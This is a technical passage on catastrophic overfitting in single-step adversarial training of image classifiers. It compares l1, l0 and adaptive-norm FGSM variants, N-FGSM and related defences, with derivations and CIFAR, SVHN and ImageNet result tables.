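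A second design widens the angle instead, which keeps the step inside the cube. Applying FGSM to a random 59% of the coordinates and leaving the rest unchanged gives a step as long as the p = 32 step, but at an angle of about 52° rather than 35°. Shortening the ordinary FGSM step to 6.1/255 gives the same length at 37°. Training with each of the three steps would compare these angles at one length. If a wide angle causes the collapse, the runs with masked coordinates should fail first. Each image should keep the same mask throughout training, because changing it every epoch would add randomness that might itself prevent a collapse.

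For a Gaussian gradient, an l2 step raises the linearized loss about 1.25 times as much as an FGSM step of the same length, because the l2 step follows the gradient exactly. A further set of runs could use an l2 step one fifth shorter, which would make the two attacks equally strong to first order. If l2 training stayed stable at the full FGSM length, where l2 is the stronger attack, neither a shorter step nor a weaker attack could explain that stability.

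## Single steps under the l1 and l0 norms

When p is below 2, the step again points in a different direction from the gradient. It concentrates on a few coordinates, whereas FGSM spreads the step evenly over all of them. Researchers have trained on single steps at p = 1 and under an l0 bound, which limits only how many coordinates change, and training can collapse in both cases.

### The l1 step and its angle

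Because the l1 step changes only the coordinate with the largest absolute gradient, it has l2 length ε and raises the linearized loss by ε‖g‖_∞. The cosine of its angle to the gradient is therefore

cos = ‖g‖_∞ / ‖g‖_2

For g = (4, 2, 1, 0.1), the cosine between the l1 step and the gradient is 4/4.58 = 0.873, an angle of 29°. If all entries have the same magnitude, the cosine is 1/√d, which is 0.018, or 89°, for the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image. The FGSM step points exactly along such a gradient. If one coordinate dominates the gradient, the l1 step is closely aligned with it, and the cosine for FGSM drops to about 1/√d.

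Less extreme gradients still give wide angles. In a gradient with 3,072 Gaussian entries, the largest entry is typically about 3.7 times the root mean square, which gives an l1 angle of 86°. A Laplace gradient is more concentrated, which narrows the l1 angle to 84° but widens the angle for FGSM.

### How the pixel range spreads the step

An image can't take the full l1 step. The usual l1 radius on CIFAR-10 is 12, with pixel values between 0 and 1, so no single value can use more than a twelfth of the budget. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, derived the best linearized step that respects this limit:

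1. Sort the coordinates by the absolute value of their gradient entries.
2. Starting with the largest, move each coordinate in the direction of its gradient's sign until it reaches 0 or 1.
3. Stop when the total change reaches ε. The last coordinate may move only part of the way.

Suppose ε = 1, the gradient is (4, 2, 1, 0.1), and the first three coordinates can move by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The step is then (0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0).

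If pixel values are uniformly distributed, a coordinate can move by 0.5 on average, so the step changes roughly 2ε coordinates. For ε = 12, Croce and Hein calculated that the expected number is 24.67, which is many more than one coordinate but less than 1% of the image.

Multi-step attacks had already moved away from the one-coordinate step. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) points out that this step makes l1 PGD very inefficient, since each iteration changes a single entry. The paper's attack, SLIDE, moves a fixed share of the coordinates, those with the largest gradients, by equal amounts. The standard share is 1%, or about 31 coordinates on CIFAR-10.

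### Collapse in l1 training

Croce and Hein trained a network on ten-step SLIDE attacks at ε = 12. It was robust at first, but around iteration 4,000 its accuracy under their stronger attack, l1-APGD, fell close to zero, while it remained robust to SLIDE. l1-APGD adjusts how many coordinates it updates per step as it runs.

Raising SLIDE's share from 1% to 5% prevented the collapse, but the network reached only about 50% robust accuracy. Training on ten steps of l1-APGD also avoided the collapse and reached 60.3% under an l1 version of AutoAttack. Croce and Hein suspect that SLIDE's perturbations all have similar sparsity, and that the network therefore never learns to resist the rest of the l1 ball.

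Going from 1% to 5% also changes the step's angle to the gradient and its l2 length. For a Gaussian gradient, spreading the same l1 budget over 154 coordinates instead of 31 reduces the angle from 73° to 58° and cuts the l2 length by more than half. The comparison therefore can't show which change prevented the collapse.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, reached a similar conclusion about fast training. Steps that pick the coordinates with the largest gradients produce sparse perturbations, and a network can overfit to these and remain vulnerable to denser ones. They also found that l1 training was more likely to collapse than l2 or l-infinity training.

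### Fast-EG-l1

Their remedy, Fast-EG-l1, takes a step along the gradient and then projects it onto an l1 ball:

δ ← Π(δ + √ε · g/‖g‖_2)

Π is the projection onto the l1 ball of radius 2ε, twice the radius used in testing. If the point lies outside the ball, the projection reduces the absolute value of every entry by the same amount, stopping at zero. This removes the smallest entries but usually keeps many more than a step that selects a few coordinates in advance.

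The table below compares the steps for a Gaussian gradient on CIFAR-10 at ε = 12. The calculations use a zero start and omit the pixel range constraint for Fast-EG-l1, whose individual changes are small. The last column gives the FGSM step with the same l2 length.

| Single step | Coordinates changed | Angle to the gradient | l2 length | Equivalent FGSM step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best l1 step within the pixel range | 25 | 77° | 2.8 | 13/255 |
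| Fast-EG-l1, projected to radius ε | 430 | 50° | 0.77 | 3.5/255 |
| Fast-EG-l1, projected to radius 2ε | 770 | 40° | 1.14 | 5.2/255 |
| FGSM at 8/255 | 3,072 | 37° | 1.74 | 8/255 |

The Fast-EG-l1 step is much denser and closer in direction to the gradient than the best l1 step, but it is also less than half as long. The best l1 step is as long as an FGSM step of 13/255, about twice the length at which plain FGSM training becomes unreliable on CIFAR-10. The Fast-EG-l1 step is below that limit, so its success too could be due to either its direction or its length.

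Jiang and colleagues compared it with other methods under AutoAttack. The radii were 12 on CIFAR-10, 6 on CIFAR-100 and 72 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | Hours on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start single step | 36.29% | 33.23% | 36.64% | 0.76 |
| GradAlign | 36.38% | 33.19% | – | 1.52 |
| N-FGSM | 44.21% | 35.79% | 30.28% | 0.65 |
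| NuAT (nuclear-norm penalty) | 48.35% | 36.46% | 45.82% | 1.01 |
| Fast-EG-l1 | 50.27% | 38.03% | 46.74% | 0.67 |
| AutoPGD (multi-step) | 55.77% | 42.18% | – | 2.58 |

Fast-EG-l1 scored highest of the fast methods on every dataset. It took about a quarter of the multi-step training time on CIFAR-10 and needs no extra memory. GradAlign did no better than the random start on CIFAR-10 and took twice as long, although it can prevent collapse in l-infinity training.

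A further experiment varied the projection radius on CIFAR-10:

| Projection radius | ε | 1.5ε | 2ε | 2.5ε | 3ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 69.70% | 78.35% | 76.14% | 72.77% | 70.05% |
| Robust accuracy | 38.15% | 48.85% | 50.27% | 49.63% | 48.10% |

Both accuracies in the first column are low, although a smaller radius weakens the training attack and normally raises clean accuracy. Early-stopped networks often show this pattern, so the run at radius ε may have collapsed and left only an early checkpoint to test. If so, a shorter and sparser step caused a collapse that a longer, denser and better-aligned step avoided. That would be evidence that length isn't the whole explanation, but it wouldn't separate the effect of the angle from that of sparsity. The run's accuracy curves would show whether it collapsed.

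### A nuclear-norm defence

Sriramanan, Gor and Feizi (2022), in *Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of ℓp Threat Models*, stabilized single-step l1 training in a different way. Their method, NCAT-l1, builds on NuAT, which adds a penalty to the loss:

λ · ‖f(X + Δ) − f(X)‖_*

Here X is a batch of images, Δ their perturbations and f the network's outputs. The nuclear norm, marked by the asterisk, is the sum of a matrix's singular values, so the penalty grows as the attack changes the outputs more. NuAT uses this penalty both to compute the attack and to train the network. NCAT-l1 adds a curriculum that increases the l1 radius and λ linearly during training, and sets λ to zero in the attack on every second batch to vary the perturbations.

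On CIFAR-10 at ε = 12, random-start single-step training ended with 0.0% robust accuracy and NuAT with 1.2%. Early stopping raised these scores to 32.5% and 36.1%. NCAT-l1 reached 55.5% without early stopping, with a standard deviation of 0.14 points over five runs. This is higher than Fast-EG-l1's score in the earlier table, but the two groups used different training procedures. NuAT scored twelve points higher in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues than it did here with early stopping.

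The curriculum alone considerably delayed the collapse of random-start training. This fits the step-length explanation, since a smaller radius early in training means shorter steps, but increasing the radius gradually might also help the network adapt.

Sriramanan and colleagues also tracked the curvature of the loss. It grew by several orders of magnitude as the network collapsed in random-start training. NuAT and NCAT had almost the same curvature until around epoch 50, when NuAT collapsed and NCAT remained stable. So low curvature at one point in training doesn't guarantee that the rest of the run will be stable.

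### Why single steps fail under an l0 bound

The l0 "norm" counts the nonzero entries of a perturbation. It isn't a true norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves the count unchanged. The general formula for the l^p step doesn't apply to it. An attack has to choose which pixels to change, and may then change each by any amount within the pixel range.

Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations*, trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the sparse-PGD attack. They tested it with Sparse-AutoAttack, a set of strong sparse attacks that could change 20 of the 1,024 pixels. Robust accuracy was 36.2% when the training attack took 20 steps and 0.0% when it took one. Letting the one-step attack change 40 or 120 pixels during training didn't prevent the collapse.

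The collapsed networks differ from those that FGSM training produces, which a shortened FGSM step can fool. Zhong and colleagues shortened the l0 perturbations in the same way on the network trained with 20 pixels:

| Fraction of the perturbation | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 69.1% | 80.4% | 88.0% | 90.2% | 90.4% |

Accuracy against one-step sparse-PGD never fell below 69%, although Sparse-AutoAttack reduced it to zero. The single step was too long, and it also changed the wrong pixels. Its perturbations had almost no pixels in common with those from Sparse-AutoAttack. Letting it change more pixels increased the overlap but made training unstable and lowered clean accuracy.

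A likely reason is that an l0 attack can move a pixel from one end of its range to the other. The gradient at the original image describes the effect of small changes, so it may rank the pixels badly when the changes are this large.

Most remedies developed for other norms failed. GradAlign and three other methods scored 0.0%, even after an extensive search for good settings. NuAT was the exception at 51.9%.

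### Loss smoothing

Zhong and colleagues trace part of the problem to how the training loss depends on the weights. A small change in the weights can make a different set of pixels the best target, so the gradient used to update the weights jumps. For two nearby settings of the weights with optimal perturbations δ_1 and δ_2, their bound on this jump is

A · ‖δ_1 − δ_2‖ + 4B

A measures how much the weight gradients of the network's outputs change with the input, and B measures how fast the outputs change with the weights. Mixing the clean loss into the adversarial loss, with weight a on the adversarial part, lowers the bound to aA · ‖δ_1 − δ_2‖ + 2(1 + a)B. Soft labels, which replace the single correct class with a probability for every class, lower a separate bound on how fast the loss itself changes.

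These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that either technique makes training smoother in practice. The experiments support using both:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, 20 pixels |
|---|---|
| One step | 0.0% |
| One step, mixed loss | 2.6% |
| One step, soft labels | 29.3% |
| One step, TRADES loss | 31.0% |
| One step, TRADES loss and soft labels | 61.4% |
| The same, with added noise | 63.0% |
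| 20 steps, TRADES loss, soft labels and noise | 65.5% |

The soft labels in the table are moving averages of the network's own predictions. TRADES combines the ordinary loss on clean images with a penalty for giving different outputs on clean and attacked images, so it also uses a form of soft label. Ordinary label smoothing, which gives every wrong class the same small probability, still led to collapse.

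The full single-step method, Fast-LS-l0, took 0.8 hours, compared with 5.4 hours for the best 20-step training. On ImageNet-100, with attacks allowed to change 200 pixels, it reached 72.4% in 44 hours, while multi-step training reached 77.8% in 360 hours. The same techniques raised Fast-EG-l1 from 45.4% to 49.2% under l1 AutoAttack, a much smaller gain than under the l0 bound.

Zhong and colleagues also measured the distance between the weight gradients from one-step and multi-step attacks. It averaged 15.8 for l0, even with only one pixel changed, and less than 0.001 for l1, l2 and l-infinity. The comparison overstates the norm's effect, because only the l0 network had collapsed.

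### Collapse outside the l-infinity norm

Catastrophic overfitting isn't specific to l-infinity training. In *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Mehouachi and Jabari claim only that, with small perturbations, it occurs mainly under l-infinity rather than l2. The l1 and l0 results are consistent with that claim, but they show that a lower-order norm isn't always safer.

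The size of the radius may matter too. The distance formulas of Zhong and colleagues, applied to their typical CIFAR-10 budgets, give a maximum l2 distance between two allowed perturbations of 26.8 under l0, 6.9 under l1, 3.5 under l-infinity and 1 under l2. Training seems to collapse most readily under the norms with the largest distances. Four norms with conventional radii are too few to establish a cause, but l2 training may appear safe as much because of its small radius as because of the direction of its step.

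A concentrated gradient widens the angle between the FGSM step and the gradient but narrows it for the l1 step. If "harmful" means a wider angle, concentration is therefore harmful only at high orders. Whether the same is true of its effect on training is untested. If a wide angle causes collapse at every order, l1 training should be most at risk when the gradient is spread evenly. Logging ‖g‖_∞/‖g‖_2 and the participation ratio PR1 during l1 runs would show whether gradients spread out before a collapse. If they became more concentrated instead, as they do when FGSM training collapses, a wide angle could not be the cause of both kinds of collapse.

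## Choosing the norm for each example during training

With a fixed norm order p, Mehouachi and Jabari had to trade stability against robustness, and the best p differed between datasets. Their adaptive l^p-FGSM instead chooses p for each image in each batch, using only the gradient that the attack already computes. One parameter, β, sets how far the step should turn from the FGSM direction towards the gradient.

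### The algorithm line by line

For each image, the algorithm takes the steps below. The example uses the gradient g = (4, 2, 1, 0.1) and β = 0.1.

1. Compute the input gradient g at the clean image, and add the small constant s to every |g_i|. (The example leaves s out.)
2. Compute the participation ratio PR1 and the entropy gap ΔH. Here they are 2.40 and 1.00.
3. Find the angle θ between the FGSM step and the gradient from cos θ = √(PR1/d). Here θ is 39.2°.
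4. Set the target cosine τ = cos((1 − β)θ). With β = 0.1, the target angle is 35.3° and τ is 0.816.
5. Compute q = 1 + (τ√(d/PR1) − 1)/ΔH, which gives 1.054, and p = q/(q − 1), which gives 19.7.
6. Take the l^p step with this order. Here it is (0.97, 0.94, 0.90, 0.80) in units of ε.
7. Update the network's weights on the attacked image.

The formula for q comes from expanding the cosine to first order around p = infinity, setting the result equal to τ, and solving for q. In the example, the angle between the step and the gradient is 35.6°, close to the target of 35.3°.

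Mehouachi and Jabari also write the target as τ = (1 + α) cos θ, where α is the relative increase in the cosine. Substituting this into the formula gives q − 1 = α/ΔH. Since p − 1 = 1/(q − 1), the order is

p = 1 + ΔH/α

If α is the same for all images, the order depends only on the entropy gap and increases with it. If β is the same for all images, α depends on the angle θ (in radians). For small β, α is about βθ tan θ.

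A third option, using the same τ for every image, would not always work with the formula. If an image's FGSM step were already closer to the gradient than τ requires, the formula would give q below 1, and the algorithm would have to fall back on FGSM. Using β avoids this because the target angle is always slightly smaller than θ.

### From β to the order

For a Gaussian gradient, θ is 37.1° and ΔH is ln 2. With β = 0.1, the target angle is 33.4° and τ is 0.835. Dividing τ by cos θ = 0.798 gives 1.047, so q is 1 + 0.047/0.693 = 1.067 and p is about 16. The exact cosine at this order is 0.832, slightly below τ.

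The table gives the same calculation for other values of β. The last two columns assume 3,072 coordinates and a radius of 8/255.

| β | Order p | Target angle | Actual angle | l2 length relative to FGSM | Equivalent FGSM step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | 37.1° | 37.1° | 1 | 8/255 |
| 0.01 | 143 | 36.7° | 36.7° | 0.94 | 7.5/255 |
| 0.04 | 37 | 35.6° | 35.6° | 0.80 | 6.4/255 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 33.4° | 33.6° | 0.59 | 4.7/255 |
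| 1 | 3.7 | 0° | 20.7° | 0.11 | 0.9/255 |

The expansion is accurate for the first four rows but not for the last. With β = 1, the target is a step exactly along the gradient, but the actual step stays more than 20° away from it.

As with a fixed order, the step's length changes much more than its direction. In 3,072 dimensions, for any gradient without zero entries, a step with p = 143 is at least 5% shorter than the FGSM step, and a step with p = 16 is at least about 40% shorter. For the Gaussian gradient, these steps point 0.4° and 3.4° away from the FGSM step.

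### How the order responds to the gradient

Mehouachi and Jabari designed the rule to give concentrated gradients a low order and evenly spread gradients a high one. Whether it does so depends on the distribution of the gradient's entries. The table below applies the rule to several idealized gradients. The last row is the earlier example, in which 3 of 3,072 entries are fifty times as large as the rest.

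| Gradient | FGSM angle | ΔH | p for β = 0.01 | p for β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost equal entries | near 0° | near 0 | 102 | 12 |
| Gaussian | 37.1° | 0.69 | 143 | 16 |
| Log-normal magnitudes | 45.0° | 0.69 | 90 | 10 |
| Laplace | 45.0° | 1.00 | 129 | 14 |
| Gamma magnitudes, shape 1/4 | 63.4° | 4.00 | 182 | 20 |
| Three large entries | 55.6° | 0.18 | 14 | 2.3 |

The gamma gradient has the widest angle and gets the highest order, which is the opposite of what Mehouachi and Jabari intended. A gradient with almost equal entries gets a lower order than a Gaussian one, even though FGSM already closely follows a gradient with almost equal entries. This happens because a more concentrated gradient usually has both a wider angle, which lowers the order, and a larger entropy gap, which raises it.

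The rule lowers the order sharply only if PR1 and the gap are both small, as in the last row. Mehouachi and Jabari saw PR1 and the gap drop together when FGSM training collapsed, so the rule could slow the collapse, mainly by shortening the step. For the gradient with three large entries and β = 0.01, the step is 45% shorter than FGSM's, but its direction differs by less than one degree.

With β = 0.1, the rule restricts the step far too much for this gradient. The target angle is 50°, but the expansion is so inaccurate here that the actual angle is 25°. The step is then only 3% as long as FGSM's, so the network would train on a nearly clean image.

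The rule might also shorten the step late, because in several runs PR1 and the gap rose moderately before they dropped. A rise in either one raises the order, so the rule would lengthen the step just before the collapse.

Zero entries in the gradient can also raise the chosen order. If a tenth of a Gaussian gradient's entries are zero and the constant s replaces them with a billionth of the typical entry, the gap rises from 0.69 to 2.7. The order for β = 0.01 then rises from 143 to about 440, which makes the attack almost FGSM. Leaving the zero entries out of the statistics and reducing d to match keeps the order at 143.

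### CIFAR-10 with a large network

Mehouachi and Jabari compared the adaptive method with other fast methods on a WideResNet-28-10. They trained for 30 epochs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), weight decay and dropout, and set β to 0.01. For the other methods, they used the hyperparameters that the original papers recommend.

At a radius of 8/255, the adaptive method reached 51.31% robust accuracy under PGD-50-10, compared with 50.12% for GradAlign and 49.51% for N-FGSM, de Jorge and colleagues' method that uses stronger noise. The next table compares the adaptive method with N-FGSM at several radii, under PGD-50-10 and AutoAttack.

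| Radius | Adaptive, PGD | N-FGSM, PGD | Adaptive, AutoAttack | N-FGSM, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 80.84% | 81.42% | 76.14% | 73.14% |
| 4/255 | 69.62% | 69.10% | 62.12% | 59.81% |
| 8/255 | 51.31% | 49.51% | 42.43% | 41.65% |
| 12/255 | 41.09% | 36.82% | 32.13% | 30.17% |
| 16/255 | 37.16% | 25.11% | 25.89% | 22.50% |

The lead under AutoAttack at 8/255 is only 0.8 points. With three seeds per method, its standard error is about 0.4 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. At 4/255, where plain FGSM does not collapse, the adaptive method beat it by half a point under AutoAttack (62.12% against 61.58%). A small gap is expected if the norm's order is high, because the two attacks are then almost the same.

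At 16/255, the adaptive method leads N-FGSM by 12 points under PGD but by only 3.4 under AutoAttack. The adaptive method's score is 11.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while N-FGSM's is only 2.6 points lower. This difference in drops could be a sign of gradient masking. But clean accuracy also differs between the two comparisons, at 63.84% and 58.43% for the adaptive method and 56.75% and 52.89% for N-FGSM, so the two sets of scores seem to come from different networks. Running both attacks on the same networks would show how much of the lead is real.

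The stability of these runs is harder to explain than their accuracy. When p was fixed, training the same type of network at 8/255 collapsed for p = 32 and above. The adaptive method stayed robust up to 16/255, even though β = 0.01 would give p = 143 if the gradients were Gaussian. The switch from Adam to SGD, weight decay and dropout may have helped, but plain FGSM still scored 0.00% at 8/255 and above in the AutoAttack comparison.

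The most likely explanation is that in practice the rule chose orders much lower than 143, as it does for the gradient with three large entries. The order would have to be about 9 for the step at 16/255 to be as short as an FGSM step of 6.5/255, which is roughly where plain FGSM becomes unreliable on a ResNet-18. A histogram of the orders chosen during training would show whether they were that low. If most were above 100, neither the small change in length nor the even smaller change in direction would convincingly explain the stability.

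### Other datasets and longer training

On SVHN, Mehouachi and Jabari kept β = 0.01 and used a PreAct ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, they used the WideResNet and raised β to 0.1. The adaptive method had larger leads under PGD-50-10 on these datasets than on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Dataset and radius | Adaptive | N-FGSM | GradAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 56.72% | 45.64% | 43.88% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 36.88% | 26.17% | 23.64% |
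| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 32.41% | 26.71% | 26.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 16/255 | 18.41% | 14.29% | 14.23% |

On SVHN at 8/255, the adaptive method also had slightly higher clean accuracy than N-FGSM and GradAlign. On CIFAR-100 at the same radius, its clean accuracy was 53.46%, about three points below N-FGSM and five below GradAlign. The AutoAttack results for this set-up cover only CIFAR-10, where the largest lead under PGD shrank considerably, so the PGD leads on SVHN and CIFAR-100 may also be too large.

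To test whether catastrophic overfitting appears late in training, Mehouachi and Jabari trained the WideResNet for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using Adam and perturbation sizes of 8/255 and 16/255. They observed none. Robustness declined slightly over time, which they identify as robust overfitting, and they recommend early stopping and cyclical learning rates to limit it. These runs are better evidence of stability than the 30-epoch runs, which may have been too short for a late collapse to appear.

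On ImageNet, they started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it adversarially for 15 epochs with β = 0.1. The other methods' scores come from de Jorge and colleagues. All are robust accuracies under PGD-50-10.

| Training method | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.21% | 25.86% | 0.08% |
| FGSM with random start | 36.86% | 25.12% | 16.49% |
| N-FGSM | 38.07% | 26.28% | 17.12% |
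| Adaptive l^p-FGSM | 37.94% | 28.35% | 19.79% |

The adaptive method scored highest at 4/255 and 6/255, but FGSM and N-FGSM were slightly better at 2/255. The leads are two to three points, and differences in training between the two research groups could explain some of the gap.

Like a fixed order p, a fixed β shortens the step more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. For a Gaussian gradient with about 150,000 entries, β = 0.1 still gives p ≈ 16, but the step is less than half as long as FGSM's. At 6/255, it is about as long as an FGSM step of 2.8/255, and plain FGSM training on ImageNet was stable even at 4/255. The shorter step alone could therefore explain why training avoided the collapse at 6/255, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of the angle.

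### Results under the FastAT protocol

Mehouachi and Jabari later tested the method under the protocol that Pan and Yao set for their benchmark, with a ResNet-18 and 100 epochs of training. They took the benchmark's FGSM code and changed only the attack step. They tried five values of β between 0.01 and 0.06 on the CIFAR-10 validation images, chose 0.04, and used it for CIFAR-100 as well. These are the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, with training time relative to FGSM:

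| Training method | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 42.49% | 37.28% | 1.00 |
| Adaptive l^p-FGSM | 82.18% | 51.97% | 46.77% | 1.02 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 53.07% | 47.77% | 0.97 |
| FGSM with noisy start and consistency term | 71.14% | 52.54% | 45.96% | 1.40 |
| Adaptive with noisy start and consistency term | 78.23% | 56.12% | 49.62% | 1.42 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 54.63% | 50.10% | 1.47 |
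| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 3.52 |

Changing the norm raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 9.5 points and took only 2% more time. But the benchmark's FGSM score comes from checkpoints saved before an early collapse, so the adaptive runs probably gained most of their advantage by training for longer. None of the three seeds collapsed, though the true rate of collapse could still be high with so few seeds.

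Twelve single-step methods scored higher than the adaptive norm alone in the benchmark's CIFAR-10 comparison. N-FGSM scored one point higher under AutoAttack with about the same amount of compute, although its clean accuracy was 3.6 points lower.

On CIFAR-100, the adaptive norm alone scored 24.27% under AutoAttack, against 24.86% for N-FGSM and 16.62% for FGSM. It did not lead under PGD-50 either, although it had in the WideResNet experiments. More importantly, its AutoAttack score does not reflect the late collapse described earlier. The title of Mehouachi and Jabari's conference paper says that adaptive norm selection "prevents" catastrophic overfitting, but the CIFAR-100 runs show that it does not do so for every dataset and choice of β. They recommend a larger β for CIFAR-100 but did not report a run using one under this protocol.

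### Adding a noisy start and a consistency term

The best single-step methods on the benchmark combine a starting point other than the clean image with a penalty for inconsistent outputs. Mehouachi and Jabari added both to the adaptive norm, keeping β at 0.04. The combined attack first adds uniform noise between −ε and ε to each pixel value and clips the result to the pixel range, which gives the starting image x_0. It then takes the l^p step from x_0 and clips to the pixel range again, but does not project back into the l-infinity cube. The training loss is

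L(x_adv) + 10 · (1/C) · ‖f(x_adv) − f(x_0)‖²

where x_adv is the attacked image, f gives the network's raw outputs and C is the number of classes. The second term is small when the step from x_0 to x_adv hardly changes the outputs.

With both additions, accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 49.62% on CIFAR-10 and 26.40% on CIFAR-100, and no seed collapsed on either dataset. The recipe had the highest PGD-50 accuracy of the methods compared on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, it was half a point behind NuAT on CIFAR-10 and a quarter of a point behind LIET, the best single-step method, on CIFAR-100. Pan has since reported higher scores for a fast method under the same protocol, 50.45% on CIFAR-10 and 27.15% on CIFAR-100.

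The FGSM control helps separate the effect of the norm from the effect of the additions. Training collapsed on one of its three seeds, which lowers its average in the table. The other two seeds reached 49.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.3 points below the adaptive version, and 75.39% clean accuracy, about three points below. So if training stays stable, the adaptive norm improves clean accuracy more than robustness.

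The evidence that the norm also improves stability is weak. If both recipes were equally likely to collapse, a single collapse in six runs would occur in an FGSM run half the time. The steps also differ in length. For Gaussian gradients, the adaptive step is about as long as an FGSM step of 6.4/255, while the control uses the full 8/255. A fairer test would repeat the control with a step of 6.4/255 and more seeds.

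The additions seem to matter more in the CIFAR-100 runs. With β = 0.04, training collapsed with the adaptive norm alone but stayed stable with the noisy start and the consistency term. Because the norm rule was the same in both cases, the difference must be due to the additions or to chance.

The consistency term could itself cause gradient masking. It compares the attacked image with the attack's noisy starting point, which Pan warns against because the penalty then flattens the loss in exactly the direction the attack uses. In Pan's experiments this destroyed robustness, so Pan's own method compares the attacked image with the clean one. The combined recipe's CIFAR-10 score was 6.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-50, a gap just above the usual range on the benchmark. This may reflect slight masking, but the effect is far milder than the failure Pan describes.

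### Choosing β

Mehouachi and Jabari used β = 0.01 for SVHN and for CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet, 0.04 for CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18, and 0.1 for CIFAR-100 with the WideResNet and for ImageNet. A reasonable starting point is therefore 0.04 for a dataset like CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for one with more classes or larger images. If training collapses, β should be increased. If training is stable but robust accuracy is low, the steps may be too short, and a smaller β may work better.

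The choice should depend on the whole validation curve, because the best checkpoint alone would make 0.04 look good on CIFAR-100. Logging the order p and the l2 length of each step also helps. If p is in the hundreds for most images, the method is nearly the same as FGSM. If p often falls below 4, the attack on many images is very weak, and the expansion behind the rule is no longer accurate.

A value of β that works on one dataset may not work on another. The rule does not measure how curved the loss is, which affects whether a step of a given length is too long for the network. Changing the radius, the image size or the length of training can therefore require a new β, even if the gradients stay about equally concentrated.

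Searching for β also uses up much of the time saved by single-step training. Trying five values with one full run each takes about as long as five FGSM runs. PGD training with weight averaging takes only 3.5 times as long as one FGSM run on the benchmark, and it gives a more robust CIFAR-10 network than the adaptive norm. Shorter trial runs would save time but could miss a late collapse. Teymourian and colleagues argue that extensive tuning for each dataset and network defeats the purpose of fast methods in general.

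## How a change of norm compares with other remedies and explanations

Lowering p changes only the rule that turns an input gradient into a perturbation. Other remedies compute the gradient at a different point, discard some of its entries, penalize changes in its direction near the input, or modify the network's weights. Several of them can prevent catastrophic overfitting while keeping the full-length sign step, so an explanation based on the norm also has to account for why they work.

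### Starting from a noisy image

de Jorge and colleagues keep the FGSM step and change where it begins. For each training image x, their N-FGSM works as follows:

1. Draw noise η, with every entry uniform between −k and k. The default is k = 2ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at x + η.
3. Train on x + η + α·sign(gradient), with α = ε by default.

N-FGSM does not clip the result back into the cube around x, so a pixel value can change by up to 3ε. Random-start FGSM does clip, so if the noise has already moved a pixel value to the edge of the cube, the attack cannot move it further in that direction. Clipping therefore removes more of the attack when the noise is stronger. De Jorge and colleagues avoid this by treating the noise as data augmentation, like a random crop, so the attack can use its full radius around the noisy image. When they added the clipping back at ε = 8/255, robust accuracy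 fell, and it fell further with stronger noise.

Neither a shorter step nor a lower-order norm explains why N-FGSM is stable, because the part of its perturbation that follows the gradient is the same length as an ordinary FGSM step. Step length still matters. With ε = 8/255 and noise of k = ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% robust accuracy, but a step of 1.5ε led to collapse. Longer steps worked with stronger noise, but lengthening the step without noise did not help.

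De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the noise works by smoothing the loss. After N-FGSM training, the loss surface looked like the one GradAlign produces, whereas FGSM training left a sharp peak along the attack direction. N-FGSM also avoided catastrophic overfitting on a long training schedule, although robust overfitting reduced its accuracy from a peak of 48.48% to 36.56% at the end.

### When noise spreads the gradient

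Mehouachi and Jabari prove a lemma about when noise in the gradient makes it less concentrated. In those cases, the noise raises PR1, the effective number of active coordinates, and so narrows the angle between the gradient and its sign vector.

Suppose we add independent noise, uniform between −M and M, to every entry of the gradient g. An entry's absolute value grows on average only if the noise can flip its sign. With M = 1, an entry of 3 ends up between 2 and 4 and still averages 3, while an entry of 0 ends up with an average absolute value of 1/2. The lemma uses two quantities:

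κ = (1/(dM²)) · Σ max(M − |g_i|, 0)²

ν = M · ‖g‖_1 / ‖g‖_2²

κ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how many entries the noise overpowers, and by how much. ν compares the noise with the size of the entries that carry most of the gradient. The noise raises the expected l1 norm by dMκ/2 and the expected squared l2 norm by dM²/3. PR1 is the squared ratio of the two norms, so it rises if the l1 norm grows fast enough. If κ > ν/3, the probability that PR1 does not fall is at least

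1 − exp( −d(κ − ν/3)² / (8(sin θ + ν)²) )

where θ is the angle between g and its sign vector.

For a Laplace gradient with 3,072 entries and M set to the mean absolute entry, κ is 0.26 and ν/3 is 0.17, so the lemma guarantees a probability of about 92%. The angle narrows from 45.0° to about 42.2°, slightly more than it would if p were lowered from infinity to 32.

Weak noise has the opposite effect. If M is smaller than every |g_i|, no sign can flip and κ is zero. The l1 norm then stays the same on average while the l2 norm grows, so the expected PR1 falls. For example, if every entry is 1 and M is 0.5, PR1 drops by about 8% and the angle increases from 0° to 16°.

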